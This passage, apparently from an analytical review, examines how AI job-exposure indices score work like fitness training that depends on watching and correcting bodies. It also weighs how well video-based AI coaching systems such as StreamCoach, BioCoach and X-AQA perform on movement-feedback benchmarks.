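The size of the gap depends on the model, not the jobs, because the models rated the same descriptions. According to *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an account of the work from Yin's own university, Northwestern, one model classed 3% of occupations as high-risk and another classed 51% that way. Accountants were highly exposed according to Claude 4.5 but much less so according to Gemini 2.5. The ranking of occupations also changed a good deal between models, so shifting all the scores up or down would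 not correct them.

Lund and colleagues report that disagreement was widest for supervisors and for jobs that, like a trainer's, mix thinking with physical work. The table of hand-made labels suggests why. Whether a model can write a routine or mend a treadmill is unlikely to cause much disagreement. Tasks like adjusting a workout for an injury are more doubtful. They involve both making a decision that can be written down and looking at the person, so both E2 and E0 are defensible.

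Unstable scores also change economists' conclusions. When Yin and colleagues used each model's scores to estimate how exposure had affected employment, the estimates for individual workers varied 2.4-fold in size. For counties, one set of scores gave a statistically significant job loss, and another gave a gain too small to distinguish from zero.

Better models may not solve the problem. Yin and colleagues call the method circular because researchers use AI to measure AI's own reach. They also think the models may differ because "exposure" has no settled meaning. In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin asks whether the word means that AI can do some tasks, that it can do most of them, that productivity will rise or that jobs will disappear. The 2023 rubric defines exposure as halving the time a task takes at equal quality, so the word's vagueness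 cannot be the whole explanation. A rater still has to guess how long a task takes now and what software someone might build, and two careful people could guess differently.

### Rating tacit knowledge directly

None of these rubrics has raters consider whether workers can explain what they do. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, tried to add this. Schaal wanted scores that would not go out of date with each new model, and so had three language models rate more than 19,000 tasks on four lasting features, drawing on Moravec's paradox. Each feature gets 0, 1 or 2, with 2 meaning easiest to automate:

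- performance variance, or how much trained workers differ in how well they do the task, on the theory that evolution has not perfected skills in which people vary widely;
- data abundance, or how many examples of the task exist in digital form;
- tacit knowledge;
- the algorithmic efficiency gap, or how far the human brain has an advantage over neural networks.

The task's score is the plain average of the four.

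Schaal finds that higher-paid occupations need more tacit knowledge, but they get lower scores for it because 2 always means easiest to automate in the prompt. A task that needs a great deal of tacit knowledge gets 0, and one that needs hardly any gets 2. This is why Schaal reports a positive relationship between tacit knowledge and wages in the abstract, but in the discussion, which refers to the scores, calls it the only factor with a negative one.

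Schaal's prompt defines tacit knowledge as judgement, intuition and skills that are hard to articulate, much as Polanyi would. But it then has the model consider whether entry-level workers usually do the task or whether it needs years of training and seniority. Riding a bicycle, Polanyi's example of tacit knowledge, would score as needing almost none because beginners can do it. Newly qualified trainers correct squats from their first day at work, so that task would probably get a middling score.

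The results also suggest that the scale mainly measures seniority. Scores for tacit knowledge tended to fall as the other three rose, so tasks that needed more tacit knowledge had, on average, more digital data and less advantage for the human brain. That fits an experienced manager's decisions at a desk but not a therapist's feel for a stiff shoulder, where the knowledge is hard to put into words, digital examples are rare and the body gives people an advantage.

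Schaal placed touch, awareness of one's own body, physical presence and complex social understanding under the efficiency gap. The prompt also uses adjusting machinery "by feel and sound" as an example of a task with little digital data. Embodied perceptual skill therefore enters this index, but under other names and with a limited effect. Correcting a squat might get 1 for variance, 1 for data, 1 for tacit knowledge and 0 for the efficiency gap, an average of 0.75 out of 2. Planning a routine might get 1, 2, 1 and 2 in the same order, an average of 1.5. Each feature counts for a quarter of the score, so a task that depended entirely on touch could lose at most half a point through the efficiency gap.

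The index's treatment of variance could be especially misleading for coaches. If the best coaches see far more than average ones, the index counts that wide variation among trained workers towards automation. The theory behind the rule concerns skills such as mathematics, which people acquired late in evolution and which vary widely between them. Seeing how another body moves is an old skill in evolutionary terms, but coaches add years of training to it, and the theory does not settle whether the old skill or the training should count.

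### Scoring what a machine could learn

Another way to look beyond present abilities is to estimate which tasks AI could learn. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) bases its index on reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts a task many times and is rewarded for good results. AI companies now rely on it heavily to improve language models. The method works best where a computer can simulate the setting and check the outcome, so the index scores how easily someone could set up such training for each task in O*NET.

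A language model first decides whether a task can be done mainly by digital means or "irreducibly requires physical embodiment". Tasks in the second group, 43.9% of the total, get zero and no further scoring. Forty-seven occupations, including dishwashers and stonemasons, scored zero on every task.

Tasks that pass the gate get a score from 1 to 10 on eight features: how objectively someone can check the result, how cheaply a computer can simulate the setting, whether the relevant information is available in digital form, how little cases vary, how short the chain of decisions is, how quickly and precisely feedback comes, whether software can operate the tools, and whether the task produces something to inspect. If S is the average of the eight, the task's score is:

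score = (S − 1) / 9 × 100

Like the 2018 questionnaire about machine learning, these features concern what a machine needs, so they would suit the correction sequence well. Tasks where "critical information is tacit or embodied" get the lowest mark on the feature for digital information, which is the most direct reference to this kind of skill in any of the rubrics. But the gate removes most tasks that need a body before they are scored on this feature.

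The gate can greatly change a trainer's score. If a model decides that watching and correcting can be done by video, it might give 3 for checking results, 2 for simulation, 2 for digital information, 3 for variation, 5 for decisions, 7 for feedback, 4 for tools and 2 for something to inspect. The average would be 3.5 and the score 28 out of 100, about half the average score for tasks that pass the gate. If the model decides that the task needs a body, the score is 0 regardless of the eight features. O*NET's sentence gives little help with this yes-or-no judgement because it does not mention where the trainer stands.

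Occupations that depend on perceiving people can score quite high if the work consists of talk. Mental health counsellors, marriage and family therapists, and substance abuse counsellors all score five to seven points above the median. A counsellor also has to notice fear or inattention and decide when to speak. Under the index, this counts as something a machine might learn because it can happen through a screen. A running coach who sees clients only on video also works through a screen, but gets the same score as coaches who work at the track because they share an occupation.

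Models agreed much more here than in the experiment by Yin and colleagues. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink repeated the scoring with two other models, and occupation scores correlated at 0.965 or higher for every pair. Each pair made the same decision at the gate for 93.6% to 95.3% of tasks. Kappa is about 0.90 for the best-matched pair, so chance explains little of their agreement. Models may find it easier to judge consistently whether a task needs a body than how much time hypothetical software would save. They could still share a mistaken idea of what trainers do.

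The gate also accounts for much of the agreement between this index and the 2023 scores. Across all tasks, the new index correlates at 0.912 with the beta scores that GPT-4 produced, but the correlation drops to 0.379 among tasks that pass the gate. With the human version of beta, it drops from 0.854 to −0.102. The two indices agree mainly in giving low scores to physical work. The new index therefore adds little independent evidence that fitness trainers have low exposure, because both indices rely on much the same assumption.

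### What a zero means

A zero for a physical task in any of these indices does not show that AI cannot do the task. In the 2023 rubric, the zero (E0) for correcting a squat applies only to the kind of AI raters had in mind, a system for text and still images. The score is also partly a matter of definition, since in-person demonstration gets E0 however capable the technology.

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink say they left out robots and other physical AI. A zero at their gate means "not examined", because the models' ratings don't cover whether anyone could train a machine to do the work. Mouchel and colleagues advise reading a low score in physical occupations as a lack of documented uses, not as evidence that the work is safe from change. Schaal's 0 for the efficiency gap comes closest to a claim that a task would be hard for machines, but it rests on a language model's reading of one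 sentence, not on a test of any machine.

An exposure score of zero can hide differences between kinds of work. A rater who classes all of a physical therapist's work as in-person care will give zero both to loosening a stiff joint and to supervising exercises, although only the first task requires touch.

Averaging the scores treats every zero as if AI could do nothing, whatever the reason for the zero. In the hand-made score for fitness trainers, five of the ten E0 tasks consist mostly of watching and speaking: correcting participants, offering alternatives in class, telling people how hard to work, teaching breathing and enforcing safety rules. If those five are unexamined, their true exposure could be anywhere from 0 to 1, and beta could be anywhere from 8/21 to 13/21 (0.38 to 0.62). Only the bottom of that range assumes that cameras make no difference. We can't calculate such a range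 for coaches and scouts, because O*NET has no task for correcting a movement and so nobody has given it a label.

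## Scores from records of AI use, and how far the indices agree

A zero in a task-based index comes from a rater's judgement about what AI could do. Records of what people actually do with AI might correct that judgement. Observed use is exposure measured from these records, and the companies that run chatbots hold most of them.

### A count, a filter and a weight

*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) describes Anthropic's measure, observed exposure, which combines O*NET's tasks, the 2023 beta labels and Claude conversations from August and November 2025. Software first matches each conversation to an O*NET task. According to *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026), the software converts the conversation and the task statements into points in one numerical space and picks the task nearest the conversation.

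As Steele and Cruz set out the rule, a task scores zero if it has fewer than 100 conversations or a beta below 0.5, which about 44% of tasks have. Any other task gets:

score = 0.5 + 0.5 × a

Here a is the share of the task's use in which people hand the work over to Claude instead of working on it with Claude. A task scores 0.5 if people never hand it over, 0.7 if they hand it over in 40% of its use, and 1 if they always do. The occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the estimated time each takes. Only work-related use counts.

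Under the rule, a task's score jumps from zero to at least 0.5 at the hundredth conversation. The rule also removes the half weight for tasks that need extra software (E2). These tasks have a beta of 0.5, so they pass the filter and can score as high as E1 tasks.

Most scores are low. Computer programmers have the highest, at 0.75, but Jadhav and Danve (2026), in *The AI Skills Shift*, report a median of zero across 756 occupations, with only 67 above 0.30. Massenkoff and McCrory found that 30% of workers are in occupations with a score of zero, including cooks, bartenders and lifeguards. Lifeguards watch people move and judge who is in trouble, so at least one job that depends on perceiving bodies has a score of zero.

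By the hand-made labels, 11 of the 21 tasks for fitness trainers could pass the filter. If people used Claude for all 11 and handed over 40% of the work, and every task took equal time, the trainer's score would be 11 × 0.7 / 21, or 0.37. If only planning routines and giving nutrition advice had enough use, the score would be 2 × 0.7 / 21, or 0.07. Correcting clients adds nothing in either case, because it is an E0 task and would score zero even if every trainer in the country used Claude for it daily.

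The filter removes some of the errors in matching conversations to tasks by discarding implausible matches. It discards little, since tasks with a beta of zero account for only 3% of Claude use. Massenkoff and McCrory take this as a sign that the rubric and real use agree. But the rubric describes a system for text and still images, and people can bring a chatbot only work that fits into a chat, so this agreement is weak evidence about whether software can correct a moving person.

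Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that they made judgement calls at every step, including the threshold and the weights, and report that the ranking of occupations hardly changes under many alternatives. But the ranking covers several hundred occupations, so it could be stable overall even if there were a large change for the few whose main task the filter removes.

### A client with a phone

The table follows five ways in which AI might enter a trainer's business, assuming that the correction task has a beta of zero.

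| What happens | What it adds to the trainer's observed exposure |
|---|---|
| A trainer has Claude draft a six-week plan | Counts towards planning |
| A trainer uploads a photograph of a client's squat and asks Claude for a cue | At best a match with the correction task, and so nothing |
| A client describes her own squat to Claude and asks what is wrong | Nothing, because she is not at work |
| A client films her squats with an app that has its own movement-tracking software | Nothing, because no conversation with Claude takes place |
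| A client uses an app built on Claude | Possibly some business traffic, but nothing if the software matches it to the correction task |

The only use that clearly counts toward the trainer's score leaves him in his job. The client with the app may have stopped paying him, which would be substitution, but his score stays the same. Yin and Ogut argue more generally that we can learn more from logs about how AI helps its users than about the workers it replaces. If trainers lost clients to apps, they would also have fewer plans to write, and their logged use could fall.

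Even the use that does count is hard to attribute to workers in a particular occupation. When Anthropic launched its Economic Index, the series of reports that supplies these data, it specified that the percentages refer to conversations related to a task, not to workers. Some of the conversations about workout plans presumably come from people who are not trainers, although limiting the data to work-related conversations should remove many of them.

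Claude's users also differ from the workforce. Yin and Ogut measured this by dividing an occupational group's share of conversations by its share of employment:

ψ = share of conversations / share of employment

Computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4% of US employment and 32% of consumer conversations with Claude, so their ψ is about 9. Food preparation workers account for 8.8% of employment and 0.7% of conversations, so their ψ is about 0.08. Yin and Ogut then rebuilt observed exposure using conversations from different sources. Changing only the source changed the estimated link between exposure and employment by a factor of up to 1.9, and replacing Anthropic's consumer conversations with its business traffic reversed the sign of the estimate.

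One proposed correction for an occupation's under-representation on the platform is to divide each score by ψ. This helps an occupation with a low score, but a task that scores zero still scores zero after the division.

Later data still leave out most work tasks. In a January 2026 report, Anthropic counted just over 3,000 different work tasks in conversations on Claude's website, about a sixth of those in O*NET, and the ten most common made up 24% of the conversations. Mouchel and colleagues list four possible reasons for low use of a task: AI may not suit it, workers may be slow to adopt AI, the platform may not cover it, or people may use something else. For correcting squats, a dedicated app is an obvious alternative. Their MIT index is nevertheless calibrated on Claude use, so it may score tasks that people do with other tools too low.

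### Other chatbots and a survey

Steele and Cruz built a measure without the feasibility filter, using Claude conversations from August 2025 and published figures on ChatGPT. They assumed that AI could do 80% of the most heavily used tasks and 50% to 70% of less used ones. For the 85% of tasks with no Claude conversations, they assumed 5%, because AI can offer useful tips about almost anything. An occupation with no conversations for any of its tasks gets 5% from the Claude half of the measure. The ChatGPT half is never below 27%, so the combined score cannot fall below about 16%. If no conversations were found for a trainer's correction task, its score would rise from zero to 5% only because of the assumption about such tasks.

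The measure does change the results for jobs that involve helping or teaching people. These have the highest exposure of any group in Steele and Cruz's study, because people often use Claude to plan lessons and to explain concepts in coaching and advising. People seldom used either chatbot to direct or care for others. The coaching in these logs is done in words, and indices already score that part of a trainer's job as exposed.

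Microsoft's measure, from *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), separates the work activities that AI assists with from those it performs. A language model labelled 200,000 anonymous conversations with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, by O*NET work activity. When a client asks why her knees drift inwards, for example, the AI assists with her exercise and performs an instructor's activity, explaining a movement. In principle, this method could credit an instructor's work to AI even when no instructor took part in the conversation.

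The distinction between assisting with a task and performing it is useful for physical work. A chatbot can assist someone who is lifting a weight, but it cannot perform the lift. Correcting the lifter falls between these cases, because a trainer can give a cue in words but has to see the lift to choose the right one. An activity label such as "instructing people" would not show whether the chatbot had analyzed a video of the lift or only read a typed question. Tomlinson and colleagues found that AI was applicable to jobs in every sector because most jobs involve some work with information. For a trainer, that work could include writing plans and giving advice.

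In *What Work Does Generative AI Do*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that measures based on chat logs put too many conversations into generic activities that span many occupations. If conversations about office training and about squats are both labeled as instruction, each raises the scores of all instructors.

Bick and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of workers about the tasks for which they use generative AI, rather than relying on logs. Exposure scores explained some of the differences in adoption between tasks and occupations, but far from all of them. In most occupations, fewer than half of the workers used AI. Such a survey could find a trainer who shows Claude photographs of his clients, a use that observed exposure would score as zero, but it would miss a former client who now uses AI instead of a trainer.

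### What startups build

Fenoaltea, Mazzilli and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the money*, measured exposure by the products that investors fund. They took AI startups with at least $500,000 in funding that were backed by Y Combinator, an American firm that funds and trains new companies. They used the language model Llama 3 to compare each startup's description with O*NET's short description of each occupation and classify whether the product matched the job. An occupation's score is its number of matching startups, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

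This method could capture a part of coaches' work that task-based indices miss. O*NET's short description of coaches covers athletes' technique but its task list does not, so a startup selling technique analysis could count towards coaches' exposure.

Athletes score low, as do magistrate judges and paediatric surgeons. Fenoaltea and colleagues note that athletes benefit from AI tools for monitoring performance and preventing injuries, but that the value of sport lies in people pushing human limits. This explains why a machine would not replace a sprinter, but it does not protect the sprinter's coach, whose job includes monitoring performance.

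The count gives a startup with no customers the same weight as one with a million. It leaves out features that large companies build into phones or watches, as well as apps from companies outside the sample. Fenoaltea and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the exercise with European startups, which makes the choice of accelerator less of a worry, but the repeat still leaves out large companies.

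They also looked at the third of occupations with the highest scores on AIOE, the index built from abilities, and compared the ones these startups target least with the rest. Social perceptiveness and instructing were more often crucial skills in the least-targeted jobs, which include marriage counsellors and high school teachers. Investors may be avoiding work that depends on reading people, or they may doubt that customers want a machine to do it.

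Fitness trainers are not in this comparison because their AIOE score is almost the lowest. In the bottom third of AIOE, startup scores are low at every level of education and training. But when Fenoaltea and colleagues counted only companies that combine AI with robots, several low-scoring occupations, especially manual ones, became highly exposed. The low scores for physical jobs therefore depend partly on which companies researchers count.

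### How far the indices agree

Steele and Cruz compared seven indices and found that they ranked jobs differently. The two based largely on Claude conversations correlated at 0.89, and the 2023 task-based scores were fairly close to AIOE. The older indices built from patents, the machine-learning questionnaire and Frey and Osborne's labels had little in common with one another or with the newer ones. The most exposed job was genetic counsellor in AIOE, wastewater treatment operator in the patent index and telemarketer in Frey and Osborne's index, while mortician came second in the questionnaire index.

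The indices also differ on jobs that depend on perceiving people. Marriage counsellors score high on AIOE, low on the startup index, and slightly above the median on the reinforcement-learning index.

A broader analysis seems to show more agreement. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (Espinal Maya, 2026) compared eleven indices across 207 occupations using principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted mix of indices, or component, that explains the most variation between occupations, then a second that explains the most of what remains. The first component explained 62% of the variation, and all eleven indices rose with it. Espinal Maya interprets it as general cognitive relevance to AI. The second explained 15% and separated indices of how far AI could help workers from indices of how far it could replace them.

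This makes the agreement look stronger than it is, because the eleven indices are not all separate attempts. They include several versions of the scores by Eloundou and colleagues, three of Webb's patent scores (for AI, robots and software), and Espinal Maya's own ratings. Adding more versions of the same index tends to increase the overlap that the analysis finds.

The method also cannot find a dimension that none of the indices measures. None of the eleven indices measures skill at watching and correcting a person's posture or movement, so that skill could not appear as a component, however much it varied between occupations. A fitness trainer and a roofer could both score low on cognitive relevance, although the trainer watches people for a living and the roofer seldom needs to.

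### Agreement between measures with a common source

Agreement between indices matters for construct validity, the extent to which a score measures what it is said to measure. If researchers measure the same thing by separate methods and get similar answers, each result supports the others, provided the methods have independent errors.

Most exposure indices draw on O*NET. Yu found a correlation of 0.83 between AIOE and the beta scores, but warned of "common-source dependence" because both use O*NET. Observed exposure has the same problem because it is calculated partly from beta, so Yu does not treat it as independent evidence of how widely people have adopted AI.

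A simple model shows how much a shared source can matter. Suppose two indices each add up three parts: true exposure (T), an error that both share (C), and an error of their own (E). If the parts are unrelated to one another and V stands for variance, the correlation between the indices is:

r = (V_T + V_C) / (V_T + V_C + V_E)

If true exposure accounts for 80% of the variance in each of the two indices and they share no error, the indices correlate at 0.8 with each other and at 0.89, the square root of 0.8, with true exposure. If true exposure and shared error each account for 40%, the indices still correlate at 0.8 with each other, but at only 0.63 with true exposure. Someone who has only the two indices cannot tell these cases apart.

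O*NET's task list for coaches omits the correction task, so indices built from that list probably share an error that comparing them would not reveal. The physical gate is another likely source of shared error, and it accounts for much of the agreement between the reinforcement-learning index and the 2023 scores.

Espinal Maya's tests of language models as raters suggest that models with a common origin agree more. Two Claude models rated how much AI could help with 114 tasks, and their ratings correlated at 0.77. Ratings of the same tasks by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini correlated at 0.41 with those of one Claude model and 0.31 with those of the other. Models from one company probably share much of their training, so they may make the same mistakes about a job. Differences in ability between the models could also explain part of the gap.

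### Thirty-five skills tested in writing

Researchers can test AI systems directly instead of relying on raters' opinions. Jadhav and Danve wrote 263 text prompts covering all 35 skills in O*NET and gave them to four language models, Llama 3.3, Mistral Large, Qwen 2.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each answer got a score from 0 to 10, and a skill's score is the average over its prompts and the four models, multiplied by ten. Mathematics scored highest at 73.2, followed by programming at 71.8. Social perceptiveness, the O*NET skill closest to reading a client, scored 51.5, and active listening scored lowest at 42.2.

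Jadhav and Danve acknowledge that their prompts leave out the physical, embodied and real-time aspects of skills. For social perceptiveness, those aspects are most of what a trainer needs. A written test can describe a client who has gone quiet and keeps glancing at the rack, and ask how she feels. But the person who wrote the prompt has already noticed the silence and the glances and decided that they matter, so the model only has to interpret them. The benchmark covers all 35 skills but still misses the rest of a trainer's perceptual skill, because O*NET classes vision and pattern detection as abilities, which the benchmark does not test.

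The scoring makes even the written results hard to interpret. To avoid having one language model judge another, Jadhav and Danve used automatic rules that reward completeness, depth and signs of reasoning, partly by length and structure, without checking whether an answer is correct. Answers to harder prompts were longer and so scored higher, averaging 61.0 against 53.2 for easy prompts. Jadhav and Danve recognise this as an artefact. A trainer's best answer is often very short. Under these rules, the cue "push the floor apart" would probably score worse than three paragraphs on the mechanics of the knee, even though a client with a barbell on her back could not use the longer answer.

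## How well machines read and correct human movement

Computer scientists have also built systems that work from video of a person moving instead of a written description. Some of the newest try to do what the trainer does in his two seconds: find the fault, decide whether to mention it, and word the correction. Many exposure indices give correcting a client a zero based on rules and raters' opinions. These researchers tested actual systems, so their results bear directly on whether those zeros are right.

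### From video to a correction

A system of this kind receives video a few frames at a time, and engineers have two main ways of analyzing it. One is pose estimation, in which a program locates the main joints in each frame and reduces the person to a moving stick figure. A squat becomes a set of changing angles at the hips, knees and ankles. The other is a video-language model, a language model that also takes in video and can write about it. A stick figure makes it easy to compare people in different clothes, but it leaves out the face and the breathing, which a trainer might use to tell fear from tiredness. A video-language model can still receive the face, but may not use it.

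The system then compares the movement with a standard. Engineers can specify the standard, for example as a recording of a good squat with a permitted error at each joint, or let the model infer it from thousands of movements paired with expert comments. The system then decides whether to comment and, if so, produces a sentence of feedback.

### Experts who comment on film

Much of this work draws on Ego-Exo4D, a collection of videos of people performing skilled activities, filmed simultaneously by a camera the performer wears and by cameras around them. Experts watched the recordings, pausing them to comment aloud. A later dataset, ExpertAF, pairs film of learners with film of experts. According to Ito (2026), in *AIDE*, ExpertAF's makers used a language model to condense the spoken comments into one sentence of advice and lists of the body parts the learner had used well or badly.

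If machines can learn unstated rules from human examples, as Autor suggested, expert comments like these are the examples they need. But the comments record which corrections an expert would make, not whether they worked. Expert feedback is also limited to three sports (soccer, basketball and rock climbing), and the soccer and basketball clips show drills, according to *Generalizing Sports Feedback Generation by Watching Competitions and Reading Books* (Rai and Kovashka, 2026).

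Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *StreamCoach*, turned this commentary into training material for live coaching. A language model split 34,058 recorded comments into 51,596 claims, each praising, criticising or just describing one detail of a movement. The team dropped 3,403 claims because two models gave different labels for whether the expert approved, and 465 because the software could not find the moment in the film. They also merged 4,151 duplicates and removed 1,816 claims that contradicted each other about the same detail of the same movement. Another model rewrote the remaining claims as short spoken feedback. The finished dataset has 1,213 sequences of basketball, soccer and bouldering (climbing low walls without ropes), about 15 hours in all, with 15,395 pieces of feedback.

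### What StreamCoach scored

Liang and colleagues trained StreamCoach, a small video-language model, on 945 of these sequences and tested it on the other 268. The model receives two frames per second of video. Every second, it writes a note on what the athlete's body is doing and how well, then outputs a marker for silence or speech. After a speech marker, it writes the feedback. It keeps all its notes, so a detail from the start of a climb can still affect a later comment after the frames have dropped out of its memory.

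The model first learned to imitate the prepared notes and feedback. In a second stage, it worked through each training video several times and received a reward for each run. A comment counted as a match if it came within two seconds of an expert's, and earned timing credit of

τ = 1 − d / 3

where d is the gap in seconds. A comment in the right second therefore earned 1, and one that was two seconds off earned a third. A language model compared the matched texts and gave further credit for naming the same detail, agreeing on whether it was good or bad, and recommending the same kind of change.

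Liang and colleagues compared StreamCoach with 11 other systems, including general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some of the results were as follows:

| System | Timing, within two seconds (0 to 1) | Share of experts' praise matched | Share of experts' criticism matched | Content (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamCoach | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 1.49 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
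| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, without training on the task | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, given the experts' timing and earlier comments | not scored | 0.51 | 0.97 | 1.69 |

StreamCoach had to respond while each video played, whereas the general models saw the whole video before answering. But the general models had not been trained on the experts' comments, so part of StreamCoach's lead could come from familiarity with what these experts tend to mention. Three other streaming models that Liang and colleagues trained on the same data scored about 0.4 for content, so training on the comments did not guarantee a good score.

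The timing scores look better than they are. If experts made n comments and the system made k, of which m matched, the score is

F1 = 2m / (n + k)

The dataset has feedback in about 28 of every 100 seconds. A program that gave feedback every second would match all 28 and score 2 × 28 / (28 + 100), or 0.44, without using the video. On a stricter version of the measure, which requires feedback to match in the same second, StreamCoach scored 0.54 and the three general models scored between 0.35 and 0.42. A two-second tolerance is also generous for a trainer. A squat takes about four seconds, so a cue that arrives two seconds late may reach the client during the next repetition.

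A content score of 5 means that the feedback made all the expert's points accurately, 3 that it was partly correct but missed at least one, and 2 that it addressed the right thing but was ambiguous or included wrong advice. An expert comment without a match counts as zero. If StreamCoach matched about 63% of the experts' comments, as the table suggests, its matched feedback averaged about 2.4. The last row of the table shows how much timing matters. The model that Liang and colleagues used to build StreamCoach, without any training on the task, outscored StreamCoach for content when it was given the times of the experts' comments and what they had said so far.

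The same language model, Qwen3-32B, judged content in both training and testing, though with different instructions. Adding a content reward raised the score from 0.82 to 1.39, but some of this gain may come from learning what that judge scores highly. Some of it is probably real, because a simpler measure of shared wording also rose, from 0.11 to 0.19.

The comparison did not include a human coach. Two experts who watch the same shot may pick different faults, so if the judge graded a second expert against the first, that expert might also score well below 5. Until someone measures that, we can't tell whether 1.49 is far from human performance or fairly close to it. Training also used only 15 hours of movement, which a full-time trainer watches in two or three days.

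### What the experts' comments leave out

The judge in the test reads the expert's comment and the system's but does not see the film. StreamCoach therefore gets no credit for detecting a real fault that the expert did not mention, and it loses marks for a correct comment when the expert was wrong. The test measures agreement with what experts put into words, which is the part of the skill that an exposure index can already describe most easily.

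The experts were also talking to a recorder, with the film paused. An athlete could hardly use a comment every three and a half seconds, and a coach on the field would leave most of them unsaid. Liang and colleagues timed each piece of feedback by when the movement it addressed ended, so a "speak" label means that an expert had an opinion about that moment, not that a coach would have interrupted. The labels don't record decisions to stay silent, such as that of the judo teacher who let a poor throw pass and waited for a better one.

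In one soccer clip, the expert remarked that the player leaned back slightly and struck the ball below its centre, but called these points "minutia" and said nothing needed to change at this stage. The software labelled the remark as criticism and produced advice to drive further through the ball. Reviewers corrected this error, but they checked only a tenth of the sequences. They found that 6.2% of the content in those sequences had no support in what the expert had said, so similar errors probably remain in the rest.

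The 1,816 contradictory claims were only about 4% of those that the software could place in the film. Removing them was sensible, since a model cannot learn from a detail labeled both good and bad. The removal lost nothing of value if the conflicts were slips, but it made the test easier if the experts held different standards or one of them had seen something the others had not, because those are some of the hardest cases.

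No athlete heard the feedback, so the test leaves out the last step of the correction sequence, watching the next attempt. Agreement with experts also may not reflect how much learners benefit. A system could repeat an expert's remarks faithfully and overwhelm a beginner, or it could correct a different fault than the expert did and help just as much, if several corrections would have worked.

### Angles, reference movements and body parts

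*From 3D Pose to Prose* (Ji, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents BioCoach, a system that compares the learner with an explicit standard. It estimates 46 joint angles in each frame and picks the 12 joints that matter most for the exercise. It finds each repetition by following the rise and fall of one angle. It then stretches the repetition to the length of a model one and compares the two at key moments, such as the bottom of a squat, where it tolerates a difference of five to ten degrees. It describes each problem it detects in a line of text, for example that the right knee has bent to 85 degrees when the exercise requires 90. A language model uses this text and the video to write the feedback.

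No trainer measures a knee this way, so BioCoach fits Susskind's idea of a machine that reaches a similar judgement without following human rules. It also makes some allowance for the client's build by estimating her height, weight, and chest, waist and hip measurements from the video. Leaving these out lowered its main score from 3.12 to 2.91 on a scale from 1 to 5. But a hip measurement does not show the shape of the hip joint, which can also affect how a person squats.

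Ji and colleagues tested BioCoach on 74 workout videos covering 23 exercises, with a language model as judge. They used two versions of the reference comments, the originals and a version in which they had rewritten everyday cues in technical terms, so that "lower your body more" became a target of 90 degrees at the elbow. With the rewritten comments, BioCoach scored 3.12, against 1.86 for the best earlier system, which they had trained on the same comments. With the originals, BioCoach scored 2.56 against 2.45, and its timing was slightly worse (0.54 against 0.56).

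Most of the advantage therefore appears when the reference answers use the same vocabulary as the system's measurements. Some learners may want feedback in joint angles, and physical therapists do use them in their notes. But a cue such as "push the floor apart" would be lost in the rewriting, and it is probably more useful than an angle in degrees to a client under a heavy bar. The earlier comments, written as a coach might speak, are closer to the trainer's job, and the joint angles helped only a little on those.

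Ito's system, AIDE, works from the stick figure alone. During training, one version of the model receives the learner's movement alongside an expert's and learns to produce feedback on the difference. A second version inherits what the first has learned but receives only the learner's movement. This is closer to a coach's situation, since coaches know the standard and don't need a demonstration each time. On 190 basketball clips, AIDE scored 43.5 out of 100 on a version of F1 for naming which of six body parts needed work. A model that never received the experts' movements scored 37.6, and one that also had an expert's movement during the test scored 45.1.

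These differences are modest, given that AIDE's own score varied by about five points between training runs. It named exactly the right set of body parts in 15.8% of clips. On 62 soccer clips it scored 38.2, below the simpler model's 46.0, which Ito attributes to the small amount of soccer data. In one of the better basketball examples, the expert said the player should jump higher. AIDE wrote that he was not jumping, while two of the other models commented on his hands and arms. Ito also used two language models as judges, and both judged AIDE's feedback better than the simpler model's, but Ito leaves a study with human experts to future work.

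### Diving scores and drifting knees

Some judgements of movement are much easier for machines than coaching. Ding, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *X-AQA*, trained one video-language model on 40,163 examples from 22 datasets covering sport, fitness, rehabilitation and general skills such as surgery. They compared it with specialised systems that other researchers had each built for a single dataset:

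| What the system judges | Measure (1 is perfect) | Best specialised system | X-AQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of a dive | Rank correlation with the official scores | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Knees too far forward in a squat | F1 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Knees drifting inwards in a squat | F1 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Elbow fault in an overhead press | F1 | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Training exercises in keyhole surgery | Accuracy | 0.86 | 0.77 |
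| Rehabilitation exercises, five types | Rank correlation with clinicians' scores | 0.54 to 0.76 | 0.18 to 0.50 |

The best systems rank dives almost exactly as judges do, which supports the view that machines can learn a trained eye. The judges have written rules, but they apply them by eye to a movement that lasts a couple of seconds. Diving suits machines, however, because every dive in the data comes with an official score and competitors perform a limited set of dives in front of much the same cameras.

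The inward knee drift that the gym trainer spots in a second is far down the table. If a system raised as many warnings as there were faulty squats, an F1 of 0.42 would mean that it caught 42% of the faults and that 58% of its warnings were false, and a client would soon learn to ignore them. F1 also depends on how common a fault is, so the gap between 0.83 for knees forward and 0.42 for knees inwards does not directly measure the difference in difficulty. Even so, Andrew Ng's rule of thumb about tasks that take a person less than a second has not yet held for this fault in these tests.

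Systems also perform much worse on material that differs from their training data. Ding and colleagues kept one dataset out of training, which covered seven fitness exercises and labelled form as good or bad. Agreement with the labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.13 for X-AQA and 0.22 for GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of the models they tried. (The two imaginary trainers who passed half of each other's faulty squats had a kappa of 0.38.) When they trained and tested X-AQA without written criteria for good form, its scores on that dataset fell. So some of what a judge of movement knows can be written in a few sentences of instructions, as Harry Collins's concept of relational tacit knowledge would lead us to expect.

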